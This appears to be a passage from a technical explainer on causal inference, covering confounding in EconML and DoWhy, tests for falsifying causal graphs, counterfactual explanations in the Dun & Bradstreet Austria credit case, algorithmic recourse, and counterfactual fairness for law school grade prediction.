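For ad spend, Dillon and colleagues got the right answer by adjusting for the other seven features. They found no evidence of an effect, with a p-value of 0.85. A high p-value can't prove that an effect is zero, but we know from the simulation's equations that this one is. They only needed to adjust for monthly usage and time since the last upgrade. Adjusting for the other five features did no harm because ad spend affects nothing in this simulation.

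For discounts it fails. After adjusting for the seven other measured features, Dillon and colleagues still got a large negative effect, although the true one is positive. Write U for the part of product need that the measured features can't predict, γ for its effect on renewal, and R for what is left of the discount after step 1. With enough data the estimate settles at

θ + γ · Cov(R, U) / Var(R).

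Need raises renewals, so γ is positive. Customers with greater need get smaller discounts, so the covariance is negative, and here the second term outweighs the first. Having data on ten million customers would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. EconML's documentation page *Orthogonal/Double Machine Learning* describes the method as one for cases where all potential confounders are observed.

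Sales calls pose a different problem, because adjusting for interactions removes the part of the calls' effect that runs through them. Dillon and colleagues recommend leaving out features that the treatment affects, but say that adjusting is generally safer when in doubt, because too little adjustment produces false effects, while too much tends to hide or split real ones. That advice is reasonable for a company deciding where to spend money, but less so for an auditor, who may be looking for an effect that the extra adjustment hides.

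Adjusting for too many variables can also produce false effects. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, demonstrate that a few "bad controls" among many good ones can seriously bias the method's estimates. The simplest case is a collider, such as account-page visits if advertising and renewal both prompt them. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) notes that neither bad controls nor hidden confounders can be tested for directly from the data.

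The company could still learn the effect of discounts by setting some at random, so that need didn't influence them. Where a company can't randomise a treatment directly, Dillon and colleagues suggest randomising a nudge towards it, such as an email encouraging some customers to try a new feature.

### The same problem in DoWhy

EconML will estimate an effect adjusted for whatever confounders the user lists. DoWhy, another Python library from Microsoft Research, requires the user to supply a graph first. Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) divide the analysis into four steps in *DoWhy*.

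| Step | The user supplies | DoWhy returns |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The data, the names of the treatment and the outcome, and a causal graph | A causal model |
| Identify | Nothing more | A formula for the effect that uses only measured variables, if it finds one |
| Estimate | A statistical method, such as EconML's double machine learning | The size of the effect, with a confidence interval on request |
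| Refute | A choice of test and its settings | A new estimate to compare with the first |

The effect of ad spend is easy to identify from the true graph of the subscription business. Monthly usage and time since the last upgrade together satisfy the back-door criterion, so the adjustment formula used for Berkeley applies here too. The user can then estimate the effect with double machine learning.

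Discounts show why identification should be a separate step. If the graph includes product need and marks it as unmeasured, there is an open path from discount through need to renewal that no measured variable can block. The graph offers no other way to identify the effect, so DoWhy has no valid formula to return, and the user knows to stop. But if the user never thought of product need and left it out, nothing in the graph would point into discount, which amounts to assuming that the company gave discounts at random. DoWhy would then return a formula that compares renewal rates at different discounts without adjustment, and the estimated effect would again be negative.

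Sharma and colleagues give an even simpler example in which every variable is measured. A treatment affects a mediator, and the mediator affects the outcome. An analyst who mistakes the mediator for a confounder adjusts for it and gets an effect of zero with a narrow confidence interval. The true effect is 9 by the example's equations, though the text gives it as 10. Sharma and colleagues warn that confidence intervals are calculated on the assumption that the graph is correct, so they overstate the certainty of the result.

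### What the refutation tests can detect

DoWhy's fourth step is its best-known feature, and its results are easy to overinterpret. PyWhy's *Refuting Effect Estimates*, part of the library's user guide, describes most of these tests as necessary conditions for a good estimate. Failing one means something is wrong with the estimate, but an estimate can pass and still be wrong, as the discount example shows.

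The **placebo treatment** test replaces the real treatment with random values and estimates the effect again. The answer should be close to zero. If it isn't, the code may contain a bug, or the method may be finding effects in noise. The test would not catch the identification error here, although Sharma and colleagues list faulty identification among the errors it can catch. Random discounts have no connection with product need, so their estimated effect would be about zero and the test would pass, even though the estimate for real discounts still had the wrong sign. A placebo effect near zero shows only that one kind of error did not turn up, so *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* goes too far when it reports placebo effects of almost zero, "which means that the estimation is valid".

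The **random common cause** test adds a column of random numbers and treats it as another confounder. The estimate should barely change, and a large change means the method is sensitive to irrelevant inputs. Despite its name, the test doesn't check for hidden confounding, because the random numbers affect neither the treatment nor the outcome, though *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses it for that purpose.

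The **data subset** test repeats the estimate on random parts of the data, which can reveal that a result depends on a few records or on too small a sample. It misses any bias that every part of the data shares. Salespeople throughout the company gave larger discounts to uninterested customers, so each random subset would produce much the same wrong answer. The false zero in the mediator example would also pass all three tests.

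The **simulated hidden confounder** is a sensitivity analysis. The user chooses how strongly an invented variable affects the treatment and the outcome, and DoWhy reports how far the estimate moves. *CauSec* (2026), a study of what drives the performance of programs that scan code for security flaws, applied it to four scanners with both strengths set at 0.05. Two estimates kept their signs, but CodeQL's went from −0.057 to 0.628 and CryptoGuard's from 0.043 to −0.161. *CauSec* rightly treats these reversals as evidence that the estimates are fragile rather than as failed tests, since nobody knows whether such a confounder exists.

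Passing this test is informative only if the simulated confounder is as strong as a real one might be. The discount estimate is large, so a weak simulated confounder probably would not change its sign, even though a real confounder produced that sign. Sensitivity analysis is more persuasive when the analyst can argue that no plausible confounder is strong enough to explain the result. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024) traces the approach to a 1959 study that showed hidden confounders could not explain away the link between smoking and cancer.

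A direct test for hidden confounding needs data from outside the original records. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) compares an average from ordinary records with the same average from a randomised trial. A gap between the two suggests confounding. A company that had run such a trial of discounts would already have an estimate of their effect on the customers in the trial, but it could use the comparison to decide whether to trust its records on other customers.

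### Testing the graph

The refutation tests start from an estimate, but we can also test parts of the graph. Every missing arrow implies that two variables are independent, sometimes only once we hold certain others fixed. In particular, once we fix a variable's direct causes, it should be independent of everything it does not affect. In the subscription graph, nothing leads from ad spend to renewal, so among customers with the same monthly usage and time since the last upgrade, ad spend should not help predict who renews. The double machine learning result for ad spend was in effect a check of this condition.

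The graph also implies conditions that can't be tested with the company's data. For example, discount and monthly usage should be unrelated among customers with equal product need, but the company has no record of need.

Several graphs can pass every available test. For example, reversing the arrow from sales calls to interactions gives a Markov equivalent graph in which interactions are a confounder, so estimating the total effect of sales calls would require adjusting for them. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so these tests cannot refute it.

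A good graph can also fail a test, because independence tests on real data raise false alarms and even good graphs leave out minor influences. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) therefore compare a graph with copies of itself in which they have shuffled the variable names. Their method, which DoWhy includes, first checks that few of the copies imply the same independences as the original, because the test cannot distinguish the original from copies that do. It then counts how many of each graph's implied independences fail in the data, and rejects the original unless it has fewer failures than about 95% of the copies. Eulig and colleagues describe a graph that passes as "corroborated (but not verified)".

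Doing better than copies of itself with shuffled names is a modest achievement for a graph. PyWhy's *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a worked example for DoWhy users, tests a generally accepted graph of protein signalling in human cells. The graph breaks 21 of its 49 conditions but still passes, because it does better than 99% of its shuffled copies. Eulig and colleagues argue that the random baseline is still surprisingly hard to beat, and that many graphs from simulated experts and causal discovery algorithms fail to do so.

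The same worked example also tests a deliberately wrong graph, with one true arrow removed and one false arrow added. The first run rejects the graph, but a second run on the same graph and data does not. The results differ because each run uses only 20 random shuffles, and the second happened to draw shuffles that fit the data less well. In the second run, DoWhy correctly suggests deleting the false arrow but doesn't suggest restoring the missing one.

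Researchers are still looking for other ways to detect incorrect causal graphs. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If a graph implies that a slightly unusual value in one variable caused an extreme value in another, that is evidence against the graph.

### Counterfactuals and root causes

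The four steps give average effects. *DoWhy-GCM* (Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension of the same name that builds a full structural causal model, which can also answer questions about individual cases. The user supplies a graph and data, and the software fits an equation for each variable. By default it can use equations of the form Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X. This extra assumption makes counterfactuals possible, because subtracting f(X) from Y recovers the noise for a particular case, as in Bob's tax example.

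The project's introduction, by the open-source organisation PyWhy, uses a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z. The equations are Y = 2X + noise and Z = 3Y + noise, and the noise usually stays within a couple of units of zero. One record has X = 0.1, Y = 6.2 and Z = 19, and the user wants to know why Z is so high. Without noise, Y would be 0.2 given this X, so Y's noise is 6. Z would be 18.6 given this Y, so Z's noise is 0.4. The root cause is therefore whatever made Y's noise so large. If Y's noise had been zero and Z's noise had stayed the same, Y would have been 0.2 and Z would have been 1.

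Reversing both arrows, so that Z affects Y and Y affects X, gives a graph that fits the ordinary data equally well. Z has no causes in this graph, so its high value must have started at Z. When Z is 19, the expected value of Y is about 6.2, so the Y value that was six units too high under the first graph is normal under this one. An engineer using this graph would therefore inspect Z instead of Y.

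DoWhy-GCM can also divide a change in an outcome among the equations that produce it. If a lender's approval rate fell between two years, an auditor could ask how much of the fall came from a change in applicants' incomes and how much from a change in the lender's rule. This method again relies on the graph, and it assumes that each equation can change without altering the others.

Both libraries are still used and maintained. Microsoft moved DoWhy to PyWhy and brought in Amazon Web Services as a partner, changes it announced in *DoWhy evolves to independent PyWhy model to help causal inference grow*. As of November 2026, the current release of DoWhy was version 0.14, from November 2025, which added another estimation method. EconML reached version 0.17.0 on 31 July 2026. According to PyWhy's *EconML* page, some of the library's methods still assume no unobserved confounders, and others need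 an instrument, a measured variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment.

### An arrow missing from a credit audit

A simulation from September 2026 shows how an error in the causal graph can affect a discrimination audit. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that a lender publish a causal graph before using a model and mark each path from a protected attribute to the decision as allowed or forbidden. They then calculate a "Causal Harm Rate", the share of applicants whose decision would flip if their gender changed, when the change acts only along forbidden paths and the allowed mediators keep their observed values.

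Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated 10,000 credit applicants, using totals published by the Palestine Monetary Authority as a guide. In the simulation, gender affects an applicant's debts and credit score, which the lender may take into account. In one version, gender also has a direct effect that cuts women's odds of a favourable outcome by about 45%. A model trained on this version approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women in the test data. They then measured the harm rate with three different graphs.

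| Graph used in the audit | Causal Harm Rate |
|---|---|
| Correct, with the arrow from gender to the decision | 0.430 |
| Arrow from gender to the decision omitted | 0.012 |
| False arrow added | 0.445 |

The applicants and the discrimination were the same each time. Omitting the arrow lowered the harm rate because the rate counts only changes that travel along forbidden paths, and that arrow was the only forbidden path. The remaining 0.012 matches the figure Kareem and Çeliktaş report for a simulated lender with no direct gender effect. It is well under their limit of 0.05, so this lender would have passed. Adding the false arrow had little effect on the rate because an extra path adds to it only if changes travel along that path. This result comes from one arrow in one simulation, though, and an arrow with no effect did change the asymmetric Shapley values.

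Kareem and Çeliktaş recommend that experts check the graph. They also test how sensitive the result is to hidden confounders, and the harm rate stays above the limit throughout, but that test uses the graph that includes the forbidden arrow. Their system attaches a digital signature and a fingerprint of the graph to each decision. The signature can prove that the lender did not alter the graph afterwards, but a lender could just as easily sign a graph that omits the arrow.

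If the model takes gender as an input, an auditor could also change the recorded gender and rerun the model. This test does not rely on a causal graph, so an omission from a graph would not hide the result.

Data can sometimes reveal a missing arrow as well. The graph without it implies that men and women of the same age, with the same debts and credit score, do equally well. An auditor could normally check this, but in this simulation no woman has the same score as a man her age, which completely violates the positivity assumption. The published equations put women's scores about 50 points below those of men of the same age, with random variation of only about one point. The 0.430 therefore depends on how the model treats combinations of gender, age and score that never occur in its data. This may be why changing gender flips 43% of decisions when the approval rates differ by only 29 percentage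 points.

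## A credit refusal in Austria: explaining what would have changed the decision

An Austrian woman known in court papers as CK wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, and the dispute went to the European Union's highest court. The judges suggested that a company might answer by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one without a causal graph. But people often take it as advice, and whether the advice works depends on how their features affect one another.

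### What Dun & Bradstreet has to explain

When a computer alone makes an important decision about someone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to supply this information. The company had already sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to say more. A federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. The company still sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city.

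The Vienna court that heard this case saw clear signs that the company had given CK false information. The score the company sent her showed very good credit, but its actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert advised that the company should disclose the data it had used about her (such as her date of birth, address and sex), its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

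The European Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's request for guidance in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), its judgment of 27 February. The judgment recognises "a genuine right to an explanation". Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. The European court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

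The judgment allows companies to do this but does not require it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the trade body for financial service providers that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough. The explanation must address the individual case, and companies that fail to provide one risk a fine.

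The judges' suggestion concerns how the scoring software behaves, so Dun & Bradstreet could follow it by changing CK's data and running the software again. CK can't do this herself, so she would have to trust the company's answer or ask a court to check it.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

The method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argued at the time that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and proposed a type of explanation that companies could give anyway. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Their definition includes the condition that "all other variables had remained constant". Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change to the person's data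 that would have led to a different decision.

Software can find such a change by solving an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ, of λ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's data, x′ is the changed data, f is the program, y′ is the target score, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises large changes to the data. In practice, the software solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ until the score is close enough to the target.

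Wachter and colleagues recommend the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, summed over the features k.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in age. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

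The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an ordinary squared distance, the software changed the student's race to white, the exam score to 28.9 and the grade average to 5.3, which is above the top of the usual four-point scale. With the recommended distance, it kept the grade average at 3.3 and changed the exam score to 33.5 and the race to white.

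The change of race shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. The same network produced the predictions for white students, but their explanations left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that when an explanation does not change a protected attribute, this is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. Even if CK's sex had also counted against her, Dun & Bradstreet could truthfully tell her that a different address would have changed her result.

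### One refusal with many explanations

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a simple loan to show what happens when people treat these explanations as advice. The lender approves an application if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which gives a total of $200,000. Each of the following changes would have been just enough to reverse the refusal.

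| What changes | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Savings only | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | $85,000 | $28,000 |

There are infinitely many other combinations of salary and savings, and which one is nearest depends on how distance is measured. With the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the nearest one changes only savings, unless salaries vary more than five times as much as savings in the data. With ordinary squared distance in dollars, the nearest one changes both, to a salary of about $75,960 and savings of about $29,810.

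A lender that gives only one explanation also decides which possibilities the applicant hears about. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several, and taking into account what the applicant can change.

### The same advice with and without an arrow

The applicant now wants recourse, which means an action that would lead to a better decision. Suppose that salary affects savings according to the equation

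savings = 0.3 × salary + U.

The applicant's U is $2,500, because their savings are $25,000 and 30% of their $75,000 salary is $22,500. If U stays fixed, as in Bob's tax example, a salary of $85,000 leads to savings of $28,000 and a total of exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the explanation that changed only salary.

If the arrow from salary to savings does not exist, the same advice fails. The applicant gets the raise, savings stay at $25,000, the total comes to $210,000 and the lender refuses again. The table shows how the result changes with the strength of the arrow.

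| Effect of an extra $1 of salary on savings | Total at a salary of $85,000 | Decision | Salary needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$0.30 | $225,000 | Approved | $85,000 |
| +$0.15 | $217,500 | Refused | $89,286 |
| None | $210,000 | Refused | $100,000 |
| −$0.10 | $205,000 | Refused | $125,000 |

The last row could describe someone whose better-paid job requires a move to an expensive city. Even the original explanation is then bad advice, because when the applicant's salary reaches $100,000, savings fall to $22,500 and the total is only $212,500. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example in which a team moves its rice paddy uphill to improve the yield, but the higher site is colder, which may cancel the benefit.

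The lender may not be able to tell from its records which row is correct. People with higher salaries might have 30 cents more in savings for every extra dollar of salary only because family wealth raised both. Family wealth would then be a confounder, and a raise would add nothing to savings.

Advice to save another $5,000 works in every row, because savings affect no other input. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features an explanation lists is guaranteed to succeed only when those features do not affect any others.

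The savings equation also ignores time. Karimi and colleagues describe it as people saving 30% of their salary. Someone who saved 30% of $75,000 a year would have the missing $5,000 in about three months without a raise. So even a graph with the right arrow can produce poor advice if its equation treats savings as adjusting all at once.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data, with a graph they assumed and equations they fitted. One model rated a 32-year-old man as a risky borrower, and the nearest counterfactual explanation required him to be 38. Their method recommended applying a year later for a loan $800 smaller, which they counted as 42% less effort. Across 50 people, advice from ordinary explanations took on average 39% more effort to follow than their method's with one type of model and 65% more with another. Their method could not have done worse, because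 it searches all the permitted actions, including those the ordinary explanations recommend. The reductions in effort are real only if the assumed graph and equations are right.

### A correct graph with unknown equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that when an action affects other features, guaranteeing recourse generally requires knowing the true equations, not just the arrows. As in the coin-flip example, no amount or type of data can replace that knowledge.

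Their proof uses two models with the same graph. Each has three features and a hidden number, which we can take to run from 0 to 10 with every value equally likely. The first two features are each 0 or 1. If they differ, the third feature equals the second when the hidden number is 0, and otherwise equals the first. If they are the same, the third feature is the hidden number in one model and 10 minus the hidden number in the other. Every value from 0 to 10 is then equally likely in both models, so no observation or experiment can distinguish them.

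Suppose a person's features are 1, 0 and 0. The third feature must have copied the second, so the hidden number is 0. If the person changes the first feature to 0, the first two become equal, and the third is 0 in one model and 10 in the other. If the lender requires the third feature to be at least 5, advice to make this change works in one model and fails in the other, and the lender cannot find out in advance which model is right.

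The proof rules out a general guarantee, but particular advice can still be safe. In the loan example, anyone who knows that a raise never reduces savings can be sure that a salary of $100,000 is enough, even without knowing the exact equation. The applicant might get a larger raise than necessary, but would not be refused again.

Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to make advice more reliable. One averages over many equations that fit the data and adds a safety margin. The other estimates the average effect of an action among people who share the features that the action would not change. They tested both on simulated loan applicants with seven features. The results below are for the simplest type of lending model, with the size of the recommended change measured relative to each feature's range.

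| How the adviser predicts the effects | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One fitted set of linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| One fitted set of flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect among similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

Advice that asks for the smallest change only just gets the applicant to the approval threshold, so an equation that slightly overestimates the benefit of that change is enough to cause a second refusal. The gaps were much smaller with the other two types of lending model, where advice based on linear equations worked 80% and 94% of the time. All the methods received the correct graph, so these figures measure only the effect of wrong equations, and the advice could fail more often if an arrow in the graph were also wrong.

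### Getting approved and becoming a better borrower

The loan applicant could also borrow $5,000 from a relative just before reapplying. The lender would then approve the loan, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay it.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls a changed decision "acceptance" and a change in the actual outcome the model is meant to predict "improvement". Its example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, which would change the prediction but not the infection, because the arrow in the causal graph runs from infection to symptoms. Vaccination could reduce the actual risk, because its arrow runs to infection.

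Their method therefore looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ,

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, x is what we know about the person beforehand and γ is the required probability. The graph now has to include the outcome itself, as well as the features. Under certain conditions on the predictor, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the score needed for approval. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this comes to 90%.

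In one test, König and colleagues simulated employers who predicted programming skill from features that included degrees and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and the causal method from the loan example both recommended only that applicants improve their GitHub profiles, for instance by recording more changes to code, and almost nobody became a better programmer by doing so. The new method recommended a degree or work experience, which took applicants more effort but did improve their skills.

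An applicant may reasonably prefer the easier route. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model can be justified if the model does something morally questionable. But applicants who only changed their profiles were also more likely to be rejected if the employer replaced its model with an equally accurate one trained on the same data.

### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. If many applicants use software to add daily commits to their GitHub profiles, those commits no longer indicate skill. If an employer then retrains its model on recent applicants, the model will give commits less weight, and applicants who followed the advice may be rejected again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no hidden confounders, advice can undermine itself in this way only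 if it recommends changing an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or if such an effect influences who receives advice or what they are advised to do.

The second route can undermine even advice to change a genuine cause. In their example, half the applicants have a degree, and autonomy, an unmeasured trait, is spread evenly among applicants from 0 to 1. Applicants are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45 with a degree or above 0.55 without one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the others only the qualified are.

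The model accepts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified. It accepts people with degrees, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. The rejected applicants must have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all get degrees, only the 18% with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, but the model can't distinguish them from anyone else with a degree. If these applicants make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of qualified people among those with degrees falls to 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

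An adviser could have avoided this by considering what each person's lack of GitHub activity implied about them. The adviser would then have found that a degree gave these people only an 18% chance of becoming qualified. An adviser who used the average effect of a degree in the whole population, which is easier to estimate, would wrongly have put their chance at 55%.

König and colleagues also show that advice to change causes remains valid under some further assumptions, for example if the unmeasured influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies. They then compared the methods in five simulated settings and on college data, for which they assumed a graph. After retraining, the acceptance rate among people who had followed the advice fell sharply for ordinary counterfactual explanations and for the causal method from the loan example, by nearly 80% in the college data. It did not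 fall in any setting for the method that aims at improvement. But the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the first two methods always recommended changing effects. The experiments show how badly such advice can fail, but they did not measure how often real lenders or employers give it.

### The case for leaving the graph out

Wachter and colleagues knew that their explanations treat features as independent, and defended this choice. One use of an explanation is to help people find mistakes in their records. If Dun & Bradstreet had an old address for CK, correcting it would not change her income or age, so rerunning the program with only the address changed would give the right answer. Wachter and colleagues also point out that accurate causal models are difficult to build and even harder to explain to the public, so a company that had to provide one might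 explain nothing.

Karimi and colleagues reply that explanations of this kind should be called "contrastive", because a real counterfactual would include the effects of the change on everything else. The objection matters in practice because Wachter and colleagues also present their explanations as a guide to getting a better decision in future. The loan example is a convincing objection to that use. The applicant who needed only a $10,000 raise was told to get $25,000, and the one who had to move to an expensive city followed the explanation and was still refused.

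The defence is much stronger when the aim is to challenge a decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup give the example of someone barred from an event because a model wrongly associates their country of origin with Covid. Learning that a different country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk would help this person object, whereas advice to get vaccinated would not. The European Court of Justice held that the main purpose of CK's right to information is to let her express her point of view and contest the decision. An explanation without a graph can serve that purpose as long as it is true and includes the data she would object to. If it mentioned her address, she could correct the address or object to its use. But the explanation would not show that moving house would get her the contract, since a move could also change other data the company uses.

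An auditor may also want to know whether some groups have to do more than others to get a better decision. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, imagine an employer that hires everyone from the majority group but requires minority applicants to have qualifications above a threshold. Their method keeps each person's group fixed and identifies what else would have to differ for that person to get the job. A minority applicant below the threshold has to improve, while an equally qualified majority applicant already has an offer. This avoids imagining an intervention on someone's race but still requires a causal model to work out how changing one feature would affect the others.

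## Predicting law school grades: counterfactual fairness and hidden causes

A law school wants to predict how applicants will do in their first year, but believes discrimination has affected the grades and test scores it would use. Deleting race and sex from the data may not help, because the scores carry some of the same information. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. Other researchers have since used their law school example to test and dispute the idea.

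### The same person in another group

Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, U the unmeasured influences and Ŷ the prediction. Counterfactual fairness requires

P( Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The arrow A←a′ means setting A to a′. Both sides concern the same person, who actually belongs to group a and has features x. Checking the condition takes the same three steps as Bob's counterfactual income, after which the program is rerun on the recalculated features. The condition uses probabilities because the record may not determine U exactly.

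Counterfactual fairness differs from leaving the protected attribute out, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges them, although it never looks at race. Suppose the preference for red is X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. To price fairly, the insurer needs race as an input so that it can calculate X − A, which equals U, and charge for aggressiveness alone.

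If a driver had been of another race, their taste in cars would also have been different, and the two changes would have cancelled out, leaving this insurer's price the same. An auditor who changed only the race on the form would see the price change and might conclude that the program discriminates. That test checks only how the program responds to its inputs, whereas counterfactual fairness also depends on how race affects taste in cars.

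Demographic parity, a simpler standard, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). An auditor can check it without a causal graph. However, a program could meet it while treating half of a group too harshly and the other half too generously. Kusner and colleagues raise this objection against standards that constrain only average effects.

### Inferring what students know

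The Law School Admission Council surveyed 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The data include each student's race, sex, grade average before law school (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and first-year law school average. A predictor is sure to be counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attributes do not affect. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected all three scores, so they could not use any of the scores directly.

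Their first fair model adds an unmeasured variable K, a student's knowledge, which affects all three scores. Nothing in the graph affects K. With R for race and S for sex, the equations are

GPA = b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S + noise

log of the expected LSAT = b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S

first-year average = k₃K + r₃R + s₃S + noise.

K has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A statistical program called Stan estimates the weights, then draws many values of K that fit each student's race, sex and scores. Students with high scores for their race and sex get high values of K. The predictor uses only these values.

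The second fair model has no knowledge variable. It first predicts each student's GPA and LSAT score from race and sex. It then predicts first-year grades from the two residuals, the amounts by which the student's actual GPA and LSAT score differ from those predictions.

Kusner and colleagues tested these models on a fifth of the students, along with two ordinary ones.

| Model | Inputs to the prediction | Root mean squared error |
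|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, GPA and LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, with residuals | GPA and LSAT residuals | 0.918 |
| Fair, with knowledge | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are 5% and 6% higher than the full model's. Some loss of accuracy is deliberate, because the actual first-year grades include effects of race and sex that a fair model should not reproduce.

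Kusner and colleagues also used the knowledge model to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, somewhat less, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference to either. The ordinary models are therefore unfair if the knowledge model is right, but the simulation can't show whether it is.

### Which assumptions data could test

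The fair models rest on several assumptions, besides the disputed one that it makes sense to imagine changing someone's race.

| Assumption | Could data test it? |
|---|---|
| The equations have the right form | Yes, with the existing records |
| One hidden variable explains whatever the three scores share beyond race and sex | Barely, because one hidden variable can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. A fourth score would allow a better test |
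| Knowledge is unrelated to race and sex | Not with these records, because the race and sex terms absorb any difference in knowledge between groups |
| Enrolled students are like the applicants the school will score | Partly, with records of rejected applicants |
| A student's knowledge or residuals would have been the same in another group | No, even with an experiment |

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge the last problem and describe such models as conjectures.

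The assumed form of the equations failed a test. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, rebuilt both fair models and compared four groups defined by race and sex. The inferred knowledge had a similar distribution in all four (p = 0.95), as expected from a model that fits race and sex terms to remove differences. The distributions of the residuals differed between groups, with p-values of 0.013 for GPA and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for LSAT. With thousands of students, even a modest difference can give a p-value that low. But the residual model assumes no difference at all, and some of its better accuracy may come from the information about race and sex that remains in the residuals.

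### A hidden cause of grades and test scores

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if the graph omits a common cause of GPA and LSAT. Model A has arrows from race to both scores and from GPA to LSAT, and its two noise terms are independent. Model B has the same arrows, but its noise terms have a correlation p, as they might if family income affected both scores. The analyst can't estimate p from the records, because a stronger effect of GPA on LSAT can produce the same pattern as a stronger hidden cause. The analyst therefore chooses a value and works out the consequences.

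1. Fit Model A, calculate each student's residuals and train a predictor on them. This predictor is counterfactually fair if Model A is correct.
2. Fit Model B with the chosen p, and use it to calculate what each student's GPA and LSAT would have been in the other group.
3. Put those scores through Model A's equations to get new residuals and a new prediction.
4. Square the difference between each student's two predictions, and average the squares over all students.

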